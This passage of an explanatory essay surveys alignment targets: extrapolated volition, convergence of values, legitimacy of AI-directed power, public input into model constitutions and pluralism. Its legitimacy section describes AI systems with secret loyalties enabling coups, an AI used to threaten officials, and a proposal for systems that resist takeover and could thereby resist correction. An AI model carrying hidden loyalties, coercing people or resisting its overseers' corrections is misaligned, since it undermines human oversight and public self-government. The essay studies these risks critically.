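We could let Maya choose the procedure, roughly as in Yudkowsky's last two clauses. But Maya today may be torn about how to reflect, or may choose badly, for instance by picking a method that locks in her opinions before she has learned much. If we ask an idealised Maya to choose instead, we first have to decide how to idealise her. Carlsmith compares this to telling a group that can't agree on a voting procedure to vote on it using the best procedure. Maya's approval of the procedure after going through it wouldn't be enough to justify it either, since someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips might well approve of the brainwashing.

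Yudkowsky accepted that different starting procedures could lead to different endpoints, each best by its own standard, as long as people ended up somewhere nice to live. That is reasonable, but it means giving up Soares's 95%, because an endpoint that is excellent by its own standard could achieve only a small part of the value possible by another endpoint's standard.

The best reply is that idealised selves could differ in many ways and still agree on a great deal. Carlsmith thinks that hardly any of a person's plausible idealised selves would want to spend their life eating bricks, so doing that would be a mistake. This fits Yudkowsky's idea that a system should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Idealisation may therefore be good at ruling out terrible futures even if it can't pick the best one. Carlsmith suggests treating idealised selves as advisers rather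 than rulers, and deciding for ourselves how far to trust each of them. A friend of Carlsmith's worried that his idealised self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answered that his friend would be free to reject that self, even if every idealisation procedure led to it.

### Whether different people would agree

Even if each person had a single idealised self, billions of these selves would still have to agree. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, examines whether most people with power would come to an accurate view of what makes the future good and care enough to act on it. Yudkowsky's proposal is less demanding because it requires agreement but not accuracy. Most of the evidence about agreement is relevant to both the proposal and the paper's question.

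People with very different outlooks already agree that health, wealth and autonomy are good. But these things are useful for almost any purpose, so the agreement may end when everybody has plenty of them. For example, someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied preferences matter can both support curing malaria. With much more advanced technology, the first might want to create minds that feel constant bliss and have hardly any preferences, but the second would think those minds had poor lives.

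People also have practical reasons to conform. The Mormon Church defended polygamy for much of the 19th century, until the US government pressured it intensely to stop. In 1890 its president announced a revelation against the practice, and today most Mormons disapprove of it. Shared values that come from pressure like this may not last without it.

Forethought argues that people agree partly because they have done so little moral reflection. Suppose two people set off from the same spot in directions that differ by five degrees. After 10 metres they are less than a metre apart, but after 100 miles they are almost nine miles apart. This comparison assumes that reflection is at least partly a random walk, which is the point in dispute. If reflection is more like walking towards a mountain that everyone can see, more of it will bring people closer together.

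Forethought argues that the abolition of slavery and the spread of democracy may not show that reflection leads people to the same values. We judge the past by values we inherited from it, so history would seem to have moved in the right direction whichever way it went. If Germany had won the Second World War, modern values might be much more authoritarian. Progress also often came from people campaigning on their own behalf, which neither the about 200 million chickens that people slaughter each day nor people who don't exist yet can do.

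Superintelligent advisers could help with disagreements that stem from factual questions. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. Forethought thinks each person might be able to run billions of simulations of their own reflection, each covering millions of years. But people with different starting points and ways of reflecting could still reach very different conclusions, even if none of them made a mistake. These arguments weaken the case for convergence, but they don't show that people would diverge.

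A defender of coherent extrapolated volition could say that convergence needn't be complete. A decent person's extrapolated wishes would give weight to everyone else's, and satisfying everyone's personal wishes would use only a tiny fraction of the universe's resources. This is a good answer for wishes about one's own life, but it doesn't cover wishes about what happens everywhere else. Suppose half of humanity wants to fill the remaining galaxies with blissful minds, and the other half wants to leave them empty. If they split the galaxies equally, each side gets about 50% of what it wanted, far less than 95%.

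A compromise like that would just about count as success for Forethought. Its paper *No Easy Eutopia* defines a future as "mostly great" if it achieves at least half the value of the best feasible future. If only a narrow range of futures qualifies, Forethought thinks the most likely way to reach one is through trade and compromise among people who partly agree. It reports that MacAskill now expects the future, if humanity survives, to achieve 5% to 10% of its potential value on average, up from his earlier estimate of under 1%. These figures are as informal as Soares's and concern a different condition, but they illustrate how much Soares's estimate depends on assuming that the problem of values is already solved.

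### Whether people today would accept the verdict

Yudkowsky was certain that something about humanity's future would horrify us, however good that future was. He imagined showing the America of 2000 to Americans of 1800. He thought even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have questioned abolishing slavery if it led to this. If they could have vetoed that future, they might have preserved a great injustice. Extrapolating people's wishes far enough to correct errors that large will probably produce results that shock them.

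Yudkowsky considered appointing a broad-minded "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome before the system acted and answer only yes or no. Suppose the Judge sees a society that lets every infant develop according to its own extrapolated wishes. At six months an infant may have no wish to become an ordinary adult, so some grow into something quite different. Their parents are weeping, and the society's philosophers have sophisticated justifications. The Judge may be repeating the error of 1800 if she says no, but if she says yes she may be approving a disaster because someone has argued for it well.

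Yudkowsky thought that friends should extrapolate each other's wishes only as far as the other person would readily agree. If Fred has heard a friend's argument and still disagrees, the friend should accept his decision, because people are bad at guessing what someone would want if they knew more, and too fond of interfering in other people's lives for their own good. But Yudkowsky didn't think a superintelligence should have the same limit, because a genie that warns Fred his wish will kill him and then grants it anyway hasn't helped him.

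If a guarantee is based on idealised wishes, the system can correct more serious mistakes the further those wishes are from people's current ones, but people are also less likely to accept the corrections. When the gap is small, people will accept the verdict once they hear the reasons, but the system can correct only simple mistakes, such as choosing the wrong box. With a large gap, it might correct a moral error on the scale of slavery, but the people affected couldn't tell the correction from a malfunction. Soares expected the best possible future to look unrecognisably alien, so the futures that would score highest on his measure may be the ones that people today are least likely to endorse.

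### Humans who serve ants

What people would endorse if they knew more is hardest to assess when they can't understand their options. Conitzer explores this through the imagined memoirs of humans who serve ants, including the anteater breeders described earlier. In these memoirs, alignment means doing what the ants would want by their own concepts. This may differ from what humans think is good for ants.

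In the first memoir, the humans do only jobs that ants understand, such as building bridges for the colony and rushing at anteaters with spears. When ants start dying in large numbers for no obvious reason, the humans have no theory of disease and aren't sure the deaths call for a response. The colonies collapse, even though the ants would presumably approve of everything the humans did for them.

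In the fifth memoir, the humans may study anything but may act only in ways that ants can recognise. This resembles a rule that an AI system must never do anything its overseers can't understand. The humans identify a deadly fungus and steer infected ants away from the colony. But ants couldn't understand an antifungal, so the humans aren't allowed to develop one, and many colonies die.

The humans in the sixth memoir may do anything except alter what the ants hold sacred, such as the ant hill. To protect the ants on Earth, the humans cover Mars with laboratories, take over other planets and begin work on meteorites and volcanoes. The ants are safe and don't know that other planets exist. They might have liked to live on some of those planets, even in slightly different hills, but the rule forbids it. Conitzer is also uneasy about devoting the whole universe to guarding one species on one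 planet.

In the seventh memoir, which comes closest to coherent extrapolated volition, a Council sends ants travelling at nearly the speed of light. The humans long ago gave up asking ants about such things, so the Council interprets the ants' behaviour and the few messages that get through. Its members disagreed about the spaceships, and there are now so many theories of what ants would want that the narrator, who helps build the ships, hasn't had time to study them all.

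More evidence might not help the Council if, as we saw, there is no fact about what real ants would want. One way of enlarging an ant's mind until it understood relativity might make the ant adventurous, another might make it fond of home, and there may be nothing about the real ant that favours either result. Carlsmith makes the same point by asking whether you would flow fast or slow if you were a river. The Council could decide to maximise the ants' pleasure minus their pain, but Conitzer notes that it would then be relying mainly on its own view of what is good for ants.

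People are much better placed than ants, because we can already describe possible futures and argue about them. Conitzer accepts that AI may never surpass us by as much as we surpass ants. It might understand every subject only about as well as a very talented person could after a lifetime's study. In that case people could still weigh in on decisions, with effort and help. He doubts AI will be this limited, partly because humans appeared so recently that we are unlikely to be near the limit of possible intelligence. He also takes our poor intuitive grasp of quantum physics, a century after its development, as some evidence that parts of the world are beyond our understanding.

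Conitzer finds it more realistic that AI systems will vastly outdo us in some respects, such as speed or engineering, while remaining weaker in others. Existing approaches to alignment could be useful for such systems even if they don't work for a true superintelligence. He also doesn't claim that his memoirs cover every kind of alignment, and he allows that some of the outcomes may be good enough. Many people might settle for the sixth, in which the ants miss some opportunities but survive. The reply about AI's limits is good but partial, because the more of an AI system's options people can learn to understand, the less they need a Council to guess at their views.

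### Reflection as something people do

People could also do the reflecting themselves. The philosopher Toby Ord uses the term *long reflection* for a period in which humanity, now safe from catastrophe, works out what it values before making choices it can't undo. During this period, real people would change their minds and then live with what they choose, whereas the humans in Conitzer's example have to guess what enlarged ants would say. If Fred needs 30 years to see why he was wrong, he would get the outcome after he had come to approve of it.

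Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* describes the conditions this reflection would require. It uses the word *viatopia* for a society that is a good place from which to choose a future. Such a society would keep many futures possible, help people examine their values, and organise public debate so that better arguments tend to win. The proposal is deliberately incomplete because Forethought thinks it would be a mistake to aim now at one narrow idea of an ideal society.

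AI systems could help people reflect. Dana's agent could find the bank statements, present Emil's side as well as he would, and leave the decision to her. Forethought expects AI eventually to reason about ethics better than any human and to produce arguments that people might never have thought of, but people might still ignore them. Someone devoted to a cause may have no interest in finding out whether reflection would undermine it.

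One objection to waiting is that about 60 million people die each year, and superintelligence might be able to save many of them. Supporters can answer that only irreversible decisions, such as who settles other galaxies, need to wait, while medicine can go ahead. Even then, the wait needs a limit. Suppose each century of waiting loses 1% of the future's value, and the first century raises the chance of a good choice from 50% to 60%. If a bad choice is worth nothing, waiting that century raises the expected value from 50% of the maximum to 59.4%. A second century is worthwhile only if it raises the chance above 60.6%. But people who disagree about values will also disagree about how much value a century of waiting loses and whether their chances have improved, so they may never agree on when to stop waiting.

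Somebody also has to stop impatient people from acting before the reflection is finished, which takes power over everyone. Forethought wants the institutions of a viatopia to be too stable to overturn easily, but that stability would also make any mistakes in their design hard to fix. Yudkowsky saw a similar danger in his own proposal, since a rule that every change needs a compromise is almost impossible to remove if removing it also needs a compromise. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends dividing power during the transition, for example by buying military AI from several providers and having several branches of government oversee it. This would make it harder for one group to end the reflection early, but it could also make it harder for everyone to coordinate on holding back.

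The last objection is that AI advisers may be biased in ways nobody can detect, since there is no set of correct answers about values to check them against. Consulting more advisers helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each adviser is wrong about a moral question 30% of the time. If you ask 11 advisers whose errors are independent, the majority is wrong only about 8% of the time, but if you ask 11 copies of one model that all make the same mistakes, the majority is still wrong 30% of the time. So when people who have consulted the same model come to agree, they may have discovered something about ethics or just absorbed the model's bias. Advisers trained in different ways would share fewer errors, but Forethought points out that relying on different advisers could also cause people who started with similar values to end up much further apart.

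## Legitimacy: who may decide what an aligned system does

The AI researcher Alan Chan asks what would still be wrong if someone had solved narrow alignment. He imagines a company called Onus that has built an AI system able to do any valuable work a person can do on a computer. Onus also has a certificate showing, as reliably as anything can, that the system does what the company intends and won't have side effects the company doesn't expect. Chan thinks Onus should not stay in control, because its leaders could make decisions that shape everyone's long-term future, even though they answer to shareholders and nobody elected them to represent humanity.

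Chan imagines that the person in charge, Ingrid, means well. She asks the system for treatments for the 100 deadliest diseases, and it finds them, but health services are slow to use them. So she has the system plan a reform and persuade officials to accept it, using some minor threats. She then decides that inequality is a major cause of illness, and uses her influence to help her preferred candidate into office. When an international crisis breaks out, she resolves it as she sees fit and founds new global institutions. Many people are alive who would otherwise have died, but Chan thinks they can still object because one person has remade large parts of the world without giving them a say. He thinks they could object even if the system gave Ingrid expert moral advice at every step.

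One reader replied that a small team of ethical people might do better with such a system than governments, which would produce awkward political compromises. Chan doubts that such a team would stay restrained, since the suffering Ingrid could see made her feel obliged to act at each step. He would rather hand the system to a more legitimate body, such as a council of major states in which each member holds part of a secret key, so that the system runs only when all of them agree. They would probably all approve cancer research but not military uses. Chan admits that governments often don't represent their citizens well, and he isn't attached to this design. But he thinks people need to plan the handover before the system exists, because afterwards rivals and governments would try to seize it, and many people would distrust any plan from Onus or its AI.

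### Power without helpers

Ingrid still needs officials to go along with her. Even dictators rely on soldiers and civil servants, as *AI-enabled coups* points out, and those people can refuse. In August 1991, the leaders of a coup in Moscow wanted to storm the Russian parliament, but an elite KGB unit refused, and the coup soon collapsed.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this obstacle in three ways. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to them personally. Someone could give systems a secret loyalty that others can't detect. Or a few senior officials could have exclusive access to superhuman abilities in weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking. They consider heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies the most likely plotters, and think established democracies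 are also at risk.

An army of AI systems that seizes the capital on a general's orders may be perfectly aligned with the general. One reader of *AI-enabled coups* remarked that if AI systems took over a country and handed it back to the person who gave the order, that would be evidence that alignment was working. Secret loyalties are harder to classify. If an army buys AI systems that secretly obey the supplier's chief executive, the systems are misaligned with the army but aligned with the executive.

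Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers audit their systems for secret loyalties, enforce rules against misuse and share their best systems with several parties. They also want governments to increase oversight of AI projects and buy critical systems from several independent providers. These measures would restore other people's ability to refuse, without making a system better at doing what its operator wants.

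The philosopher Simon Friederich concludes, more radically, that liberal democracies may do best not to aim for obedient systems at all. He borrows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between *transition risks*, which end once a change is complete, and *state risks*, which last as long as a situation does. Misaligned AI is mainly a transition risk, because most of the danger disappears once people know how to align systems. Powerful aligned AI is a state risk, because somebody could misuse it at any time while it exists. To illustrate with figures that are not Friederich's, suppose the transition carries a single 20% risk of catastrophe and obedient AI carries a 1% risk every year. After 23 years the total risk from obedient AI is higher, and after a century it is about 63%. Friederich thinks that sooner or later an operator would almost certainly not be benevolent.

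Friederich argues that regulating who may use the systems would not be enough. An AI system aligned with a president is like a police force that puts the president's wishes above the law. If the president ignored the rules, only other people could resist, and they would be much weaker. He instead proposes *symbiosis*, in which the systems would serve human welfare and respect people's rights but be independent enough to resist anyone who tried to take them over. He compares them to a constitutional court and to universities, whose academic freedom helps them resist powerful people.

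Someone who uses a broad definition of alignment could call Friederich's systems aligned, and he accepts this. The more serious objection is that a system that can resist a would-be dictator can also resist people trying to correct a mistake in it. Friederich warns that racing to build such systems before less democratic countries do would be very dangerous if misalignment is the larger risk. His proposal also needs somebody to decide which rights the systems defend and what counts as an attempted takeover, and that person could be Ingrid.

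### The right to rule and acceptance of the ruler

Power is legitimate in the normative sense if its holders have a right to it. The philosopher John Rawls held that political power is legitimate when it follows a constitution whose essentials all citizens, as free and equal people, could reasonably be expected to endorse. Power is legitimate in the sociological sense if the people subject to it believe it is rightful. The sociologist Max Weber used this sense to explain why people obey officials who follow recognised rules. The psychologist Tom Tyler later found that people obey the law largely because they consider the authorities and their procedures fair, not only because they expect to benefit.

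A good outcome is neither necessary nor sufficient for legitimacy in the normative sense, which concerns whether anyone had the right to bring that outcome about.

| | People's health improves | People's health gets worse |
|---|---|---|
| The decision-maker had the right to decide | An elected government adopts an AI system to plan vaccinations after a public debate, and it saves lives | The same government adopts another system in the same way, and an honest mistake in its design costs lives |
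| The decision-maker had no such right | Ingrid threatens officials until they use her treatments | A general seizes power with loyal AI systems and shuts the hospitals |

People may also see power as legitimate for reasons that don't give anyone a right to it. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) describes a study in which people in China rated government policies. They considered a policy more legitimate if the government had followed legal forms, even without independent courts or guaranteed rights, and even if the policy was to censor online speech. Voice, respectful treatment and neutrality had a larger effect than following legal forms. A company could similarly win acceptance with handbooks and review boards that change nothing, which Abiri calls *legitimacy-washing*.

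Abiri uses the sociological sense and argues that a perfectly benevolent AI could still face a crisis of legitimacy. The main example is social media. Platforms let far more people publish and organise, but the public came to question why a handful of companies should set the rules for speech. Meta responded by creating an Oversight Board that reviews its decisions much as a court would. The board could make those decisions fairer, but it could not justify Meta's power to set the rules.

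Many critics of the platforms also objected to results, such as polarisation and false information, so the example doesn't show what people would do if the results were good. Research on procedures is better evidence that acceptance depends on more than the result. People are more willing to accept decisions that go against them if they think the process was fair, a finding that *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes as replicated in legal, medical and economic settings.

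Abiri proposes three principles for regulators. *Integration* means making the rules for AI systems in institutions that people already recognise as representing them. *Familiarity* means explaining the rules in forms that people know how to use. *Contestation* means that people can challenge a decision, have someone impartial reconsider it and get a remedy. In the patrol case, the town council could adopt the rules for the software at a public meeting, and the police could publish a plain account of the factors that determine which streets officers patrol. Residents could appeal to a reviewer who could change both the patrols and the rules. These measures might persuade residents to accept the arrangement, but a resident could still lose every appeal and be stopped as often as before.

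### Three routes to fair principles

Gabriel thinks the main task for theorists is to find fair principles for AI, which people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection, rather than to find the true moral principles. He explores three ways to find fair principles.

One approach is to look for an *overlapping consensus*, a set of principles that people accept for different reasons. Gabriel (2020) considers human rights particularly promising because people can justify them from African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions. Such principles would not impose one group's values on everyone else, but they would leave many questions open. Two people can agree that everyone has a right to privacy and to security and still disagree about whether software should direct police patrols.

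Another is Rawls's *veil of ignorance*, a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing what position they will have in society. Suppose a town has ten districts of equal size. With the patrol software, life is worth 8 to residents of nine districts and 2 to residents of the tenth. With equal patrols, it is worth 7 to everyone. A resident who knows she lives in one of the nine will choose the software. Behind the veil, she has to consider that she might live in the tenth. Rawls thought people would then give priority to the worst-off, which favours equal patrols. The economist John Harsanyi argued that they would maximise their expected welfare, which favours the software, because its average is 7.4. The veil keeps people from favouring their own position, but the result still depends on how they should think about risk.

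The remaining route is social choice, which uses voting or some other method to combine the views of real people instead of hypothetical ones. It doesn't require people to agree in advance. But Arrow's theorem shows that no method of turning everyone's rankings of three or more options into a single ranking can meet all of his conditions, so somebody still has to decide which to give up.

### Reasons owed to the people affected

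In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) base their account of alignment itself on the search for fair principles. They criticise two popular alignment targets, human intentions and the standard that a system should be "helpful, honest and harmless", which researchers at Anthropic proposed in 2021. They argue that both targets are incomplete because they give a system too little guidance when several parties are involved, and that the usual justification for them is of the wrong kind.

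Suppose a council uses an AI system to offer ten flats to a hundred families. The council's intentions settle some questions, but the families have intentions too, and "follow human intentions" doesn't specify whose matter most. "Helpful, honest and harmless" doesn't settle this either, because helping one family means leaving another in a hostel, and honesty only requires the system to tell that family so. The system also needs a principle for comparing the families' claims.

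Suppose a family that gets nothing asks why it should accept this. The council could answer that the system did what the council wanted. The developer could add that it chose its three words because they are simple and memorable and seemed to capture most of what it was looking for, which is roughly how Anthropic's researchers explained their choice. These may be good reasons for the council and the developer, but they don't give the family a reason to accept the result. Gabriel and Keeling think an AI system's operation has to be justifiable to the people it affects, including those who disagree about what is valuable.

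Their alternative is to align systems with principles that result from a fair process. The families, the council and other residents might agree to put the greatest need first and draw lots between equal cases. The council could then give the rejected family a reason that doesn't depend on the family sharing the council's values. A different process might produce different principles for a system that teaches chess, so the account can adapt to context, unlike a single formula. It also covers failures that the other definitions don't. If the system ignores one family's medical evidence, it is misaligned on this account even if the council is content and nobody notices.

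This account brings alignment closer to endorsement than narrow alignment does, because it includes a reason that the people affected could accept. But, as with role-based standards, they could accept the principles and still reject the outcome.

### Whether a fair process needs its own justification

An obvious reply to Gabriel and Keeling is that they have only replaced one disagreement with another, since people who disagree about who should get a flat may also disagree about what makes a process fair. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk at AI & Humanity Lab, draws on the philosopher John Broome's view that fairness requires respecting claims in proportion to their strength. If one family's claim to the last flat is twice as strong as another's, this might mean holding a lottery that gives the first family two chances in three. Some people would find that fairer than giving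 the weaker claim no chance, but others would be appalled that a family in greater need could lose to one in less need.

Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, describe a bootstrapping problem: every democratic procedure relies on moral assumptions, such as that votes should be equal, and some of the people affected might reasonably reject them. If nothing justifies the procedure, it can't justify its results. A related problem is how much agreement to require. Principles that everyone has to accept may be too vague to guide a system, and if somebody fills in the details afterwards, not everyone has agreed to those details.

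The account does seem to replace one problem with another, but the new problem may be easier. People who can't agree which of two children should have the window seat often agree to toss a coin. Rawls called cases like this *pure procedural justice*, in which an outcome is just solely because the process that led to it was fair. A criminal trial is different, because the defendant is guilty or innocent whatever the court decides, and a fair trial can convict an innocent person. Many decisions about AI look more like trials than coin tosses. If a fair process produced a rule that let a medical system ignore pain in children, the process would not make the rule right. Gabriel seems to agree, since he has also argued that AI systems which shape society's basic institutions must support citizens' rights and promote fair outcomes, especially for the worst-off.

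The process also has to involve the people affected, and it is unclear whether an AI system could stand in for them. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) describes a proposal for systems to anticipate the counterarguments that affected people would make. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas, whose work inspired the idea, wanted real discussion with those people. The paper also cites evidence that simulations by language models don't yet meet standards for deliberation and representation on contested ethical questions.

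### Citizens or experts

If people can't agree on a process, they could ask experts in ethics to choose the principles. Steingrüber and Baum call this the *epistocratic* approach and compare it with the *democratic* one, in which the people affected decide. They start from what they call a justificatory gap. If we knew which principles were correct, we could justify a system by showing that it followed them, but reasonable people disagree about the principles, and we aren't sure that correct ones exist. Supporters of the democratic approach hope to fill this gap with a political justification, which is that everybody had a say.

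One argument for democracy is that it might produce better decisions. People may know their own interests better than experts do, though they sometimes seem to vote against them. Also, by Condorcet's jury theorem, the majority of a large group is very likely to be right if people judge independently, like the AI advisers described earlier, and each is more likely to be right than wrong. But if 101 people each have only a 40% chance of being right, the majority is right about 2% of the time. Experts could also vote, and each might have a better chance of being right. The theorem also assumes that the question has a correct answer, and doubt about that was the original reason for turning to democracy.

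The more promising argument for Steingrüber and Baum is about coercion. Suppose your AI assistant refuses to buy meat because its designers think that eating it is wrong. They are restricting what you can do on the basis of values you don't share. To show that this favours democracy, its defenders have to establish four claims:

1. People who design an AI system's principles can coerce its users.
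2. Without further justification, this coercion is wrong.
3. A democratic process can justify it.
4. Experts can neither justify it nor prevent it.

Steingrüber and Baum find problems with all four claims. You aren't coerced if you can easily use another assistant or walk to the butcher, just as a vegan supermarket doesn't coerce you by not selling steak. So experts could set the principles without coercing anyone, as long as no single assistant becomes the standard way to shop. Claim 3 faces the bootstrapping problem.

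Experts might also be able to justify coercion with a rule for acting under moral uncertainty, such as choosing the option with the highest expected moral value. Suppose they are 70% confident that buying the meat is fine and worth 1, and 30% confident that it is seriously wrong and worth −10. The expected value of buying it is 0.7 − 3 = −2.3, so under this rule the assistant should refuse, even though the experts think the purchase is probably fine. This justification is coherent but unlikely to satisfy the customer, who can ask why the experts' uncertainty should decide what she buys.

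Steingrüber and Baum conclude that neither approach may be enough on its own, and suggest combining expert judgement with public input and measures to prevent AI monopolies. Their point about choice works well for assistants but less well for systems that affect people who don't use them. The argument for giving people a say is much stronger in these cases, because the residents can't switch to a different police force and the families can't apply to another council for the same flats.

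### Asking the public

Researchers and companies have tried several ways of deciding which principles an AI system should follow. Laura Weidinger and colleagues tested the veil of ignorance, in which people choose principles without knowing their own position. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (2023) reports five studies with 2,508 participants. In one version, each participant played a wood-gathering game with three computer-controlled players. Some players had fields full of trees, while others had fields with few. Participants chose whether an AI assistant should maximise the group's total or help the worst-off. Those who didn't yet know which field they would have were more likely to choose helping the worst-off than those who did. They mentioned fairness more often when explaining their choice, and were more likely to stand by it after learning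 their position, even if changing it would have benefited them.

This is encouraging for the veil of ignorance, because people stood by their choices when they knew how those choices affected their own interests. But the participants chose between only two ready-made principles, with little money at stake, and the other players in the game weren't people who could complain.

*Collective Constitutional AI* describes a 2023 attempt by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to let the public write a chatbot's principles. They asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules and vote on each other's proposals, which produced 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes. The organisers turned the statements with broad support into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model. About half of its content overlapped with the one Anthropic had written. A model trained on the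 public's constitution showed less bias across nine social categories than one trained on Anthropic's, and did about as well at language and mathematics.

The organisers chose statements that people in different opinion groups supported. This is a reasonable way to look for an overlapping consensus, but it excluded statements on which the groups disagreed. The trial therefore shows that about 1,000 people can produce usable principles where they agree, but it gives less guidance on how a model should handle their disagreements.

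OpenAI ran a larger comparison using its Model Spec, a public document that describes how its models should behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), the company surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world about model behavior and found that their views largely agreed with the Spec. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) puts the agreement at 80% and says that participants originally came from more than 50 countries. OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposals for changing the Spec. It adopted some, deferred others and set the rest aside for reasons of principle or feasibility, according to Longterm Wiki, and released the data for other researchers to use.

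An overall agreement rate like 80% can describe very different situations. If 1,000 people each answer ten questions, 80% could mean that everybody agrees with the Spec on eight of them. It could also mean that 800 people agree on all ten and 200 agree on none, in which case the 200 would have good reason to say that the Spec doesn't represent them.

In a follow-up study, OpenAI collected more detailed judgements. After ranking several answers to a prompt, participants saw six features that an answer could have and rated each from −10 (the model should avoid it) to 10 (the model should include it). They could also write and rate their own features. A developer can learn from these ratings what people care about and how much, which a ranking doesn't show. But participants didn't see the features that others had written, so they couldn't be persuaded by each other's reasons or reply to them.

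*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) contrasts these exercises with most work on alignment, which gives the public no meaningful role, whereas citizens can at least in principle shape the law by lobbying legislators, commenting on proposed regulations and serving on juries. But OpenAI still chose the questions and decided which proposals to accept. Abiri would require a public process to publish its materials, and would require whoever adopts the rules to accept the public's proposals or explain why not. OpenAI did some of this voluntarily, so it could also stop.

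### Anthropic's constitution

In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its model Claude. Amanda Askell, an Anthropic philosopher, was the main author. Other contributors included Carlsmith, whose definition of solving the alignment problem we discussed earlier, and Anthropic's Chris Olah, Jared Kaplan and Holden Karnofsky. Several Claude models also contributed, but the public had no vote on the text.

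Anthropic wants Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately, just as a soldier or an official might refuse. This reasoning resembles that of Davidson and colleagues. To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude should consider how someone is gaining it, whether courts, elections or a free press can hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. Winning an election or building a better product counts as fair, but fraud and evading constitutional limits do not. Claude must never help with an attempt to seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, whatever the arguments for it.

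If training makes Claude behave like this, it will sometimes refuse to do what its operator wants, a limited version of what Friederich proposed. It would refuse to pass on Ingrid's threats. Her lobbying would be harder to judge, because it is legal and open, and no single step gives her extreme control. The test works better against a sudden coup than against a slow accumulation of influence or the gradual disempowerment that could occur without anyone seeking power.

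Anthropic also had to explain why its decisions about overseeing Claude should prevail when Claude disagrees. It argues that current laws and norms make it responsible for training and overseeing Claude, and that a model which chose its own overseer would be dangerous. It doesn't claim special wisdom, and it accepts that present arrangements for overseeing AI are far from ideal. Its argument is a good reason for Claude not to choose its own overseer, but it doesn't show that the public should be content with the arrangement, since Onus could say the same about its own system.

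Abiri suggests keeping the idea of a constitution but changing who writes it. In *public constitutional AI*, a legislature, regulator or other recognised body would adopt a model's principles through a public procedure, publish its reasons and revise the principles regularly. Citizens' assemblies, in which a representative group of people hears both sides before deciding, could contribute. Auditors could then check the model's behaviour against the public text. But companies offer the same model in many countries, and a user in Kenya has no more say in a law passed in Washington than in a document written at Anthropic. Abiri proposes letting each country add its own rules to a shared base. Kenyans would then have a say in the additions, but if the base were written in Washington, they could change only what it left open.

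## Pluralism: serving people who keep disagreeing

If Kenya added its own rules to a shared constitution for AI, Kenyans would still disagree about what those rules should be. A developer could look for the correct rules or for a fair way to choose them. Pluralists would rather build systems that can serve people who keep disagreeing.

"Pluralism" can mean the fact that people disagree, a thesis about values, or an aim for designers, and none of these implies the others. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin defended the thesis, holding that genuine values such as liberty and equality can conflict and that no common scale exists for weighing them against each other. Disagreement doesn't prove him right, because people also disagree about questions with a single correct answer, such as the age of the Earth. His thesis could also be true in a town where everyone agreed, if they all felt torn between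 the same values. A designer who believes in one true morality can still aim for pluralism, perhaps because she doesn't trust AI companies to find that morality.

### Three forms and one question

In *Position* (2024), Sorensen, Moore and colleagues define three ways for a model to be pluralistic. A model has *Overton pluralism* if it gives all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable at a given time. An answer counts as reasonable if suggestive but inconclusive evidence supports it, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. A model has *steerable pluralism* if it can answer faithfully from a perspective that someone specifies. It has *distributional pluralism* if it gives each answer as often as a particular population does.

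Suppose each of a town's 1,000 residents asks a chatbot whether eating meat is wrong. Of these residents, 600 think it is fine, 300 think it is wrong unless the animal lived well, and 100 think it is always wrong.

| Type of chatbot | What each resident reads | Residents who read their own view | Residents who read any other view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | All three views | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Steerable, if everyone asks for their own perspective | Their own view | 1,000 | 0 |
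| Distributional | One view, picked at random with a chance of 60%, 30% or 10% | About 460 | About 540 |
| Not pluralistic: always gives the majority view | That meat is fine | 600 | 400 |

The distributional chatbot gives 460 people their own view on average (60% of 600, plus 30% of 300, plus 10% of 100), while the one that always sides with the majority does so for 600. This makes the distributional chatbot a strange adviser, but Sorensen and colleagues recommend this form mainly for other purposes, such as trying out a survey before putting it to real people. A researcher testing a survey needs the spread of 60, 30 and 10.

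Each form also leaves something for a designer to decide. The Overton chatbot gives a view held by 100 people as much room as one held by 600, which can create a false impression of balance. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each view has. They also suggest a minimum level of support, but a 15% minimum would exclude the view that eating meat is always wrong. The steerable chatbot needs a default for people who don't mention a perspective, and it may stereotype those who do, for instance by assuming that every Hindu is a vegetarian. The distributional chatbot needs a population to match, and it is unclear which population that should be for a product used worldwide.

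One model can't have all three properties at once, since it can't present every view and also present only one, picked at random. Sorensen and colleagues also accept that most of machine learning is incompatible with Berlin's thesis, because it trades values off on a single scale, as a utility function does.

### How training narrows the answers

A language model first learns to predict text, which rewards it for producing each opinion about as often as people write it. Developers then train it towards answers that raters prefer, and nothing in this later stage preserves the proportions. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, set out the standard formula for the result. In reinforcement learning from human feedback with a penalty for moving away from the original model, the ideal trained model gives an answer y with a probability proportional to

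Pr<sub>original</sub>(y) × e<sup>βr(y)</sup>,

where r(y) is the answer's reward and a larger β means a weaker penalty. Suppose the original model matches the town, and the reward for "meat is fine" is higher than for the other two answers by only 0.2. If β is 10, the trained model says that meat is fine 92% of the time. If β is 25, it does so more than 99% of the time. A slight preference among the raters has almost eliminated the views of 400 people.

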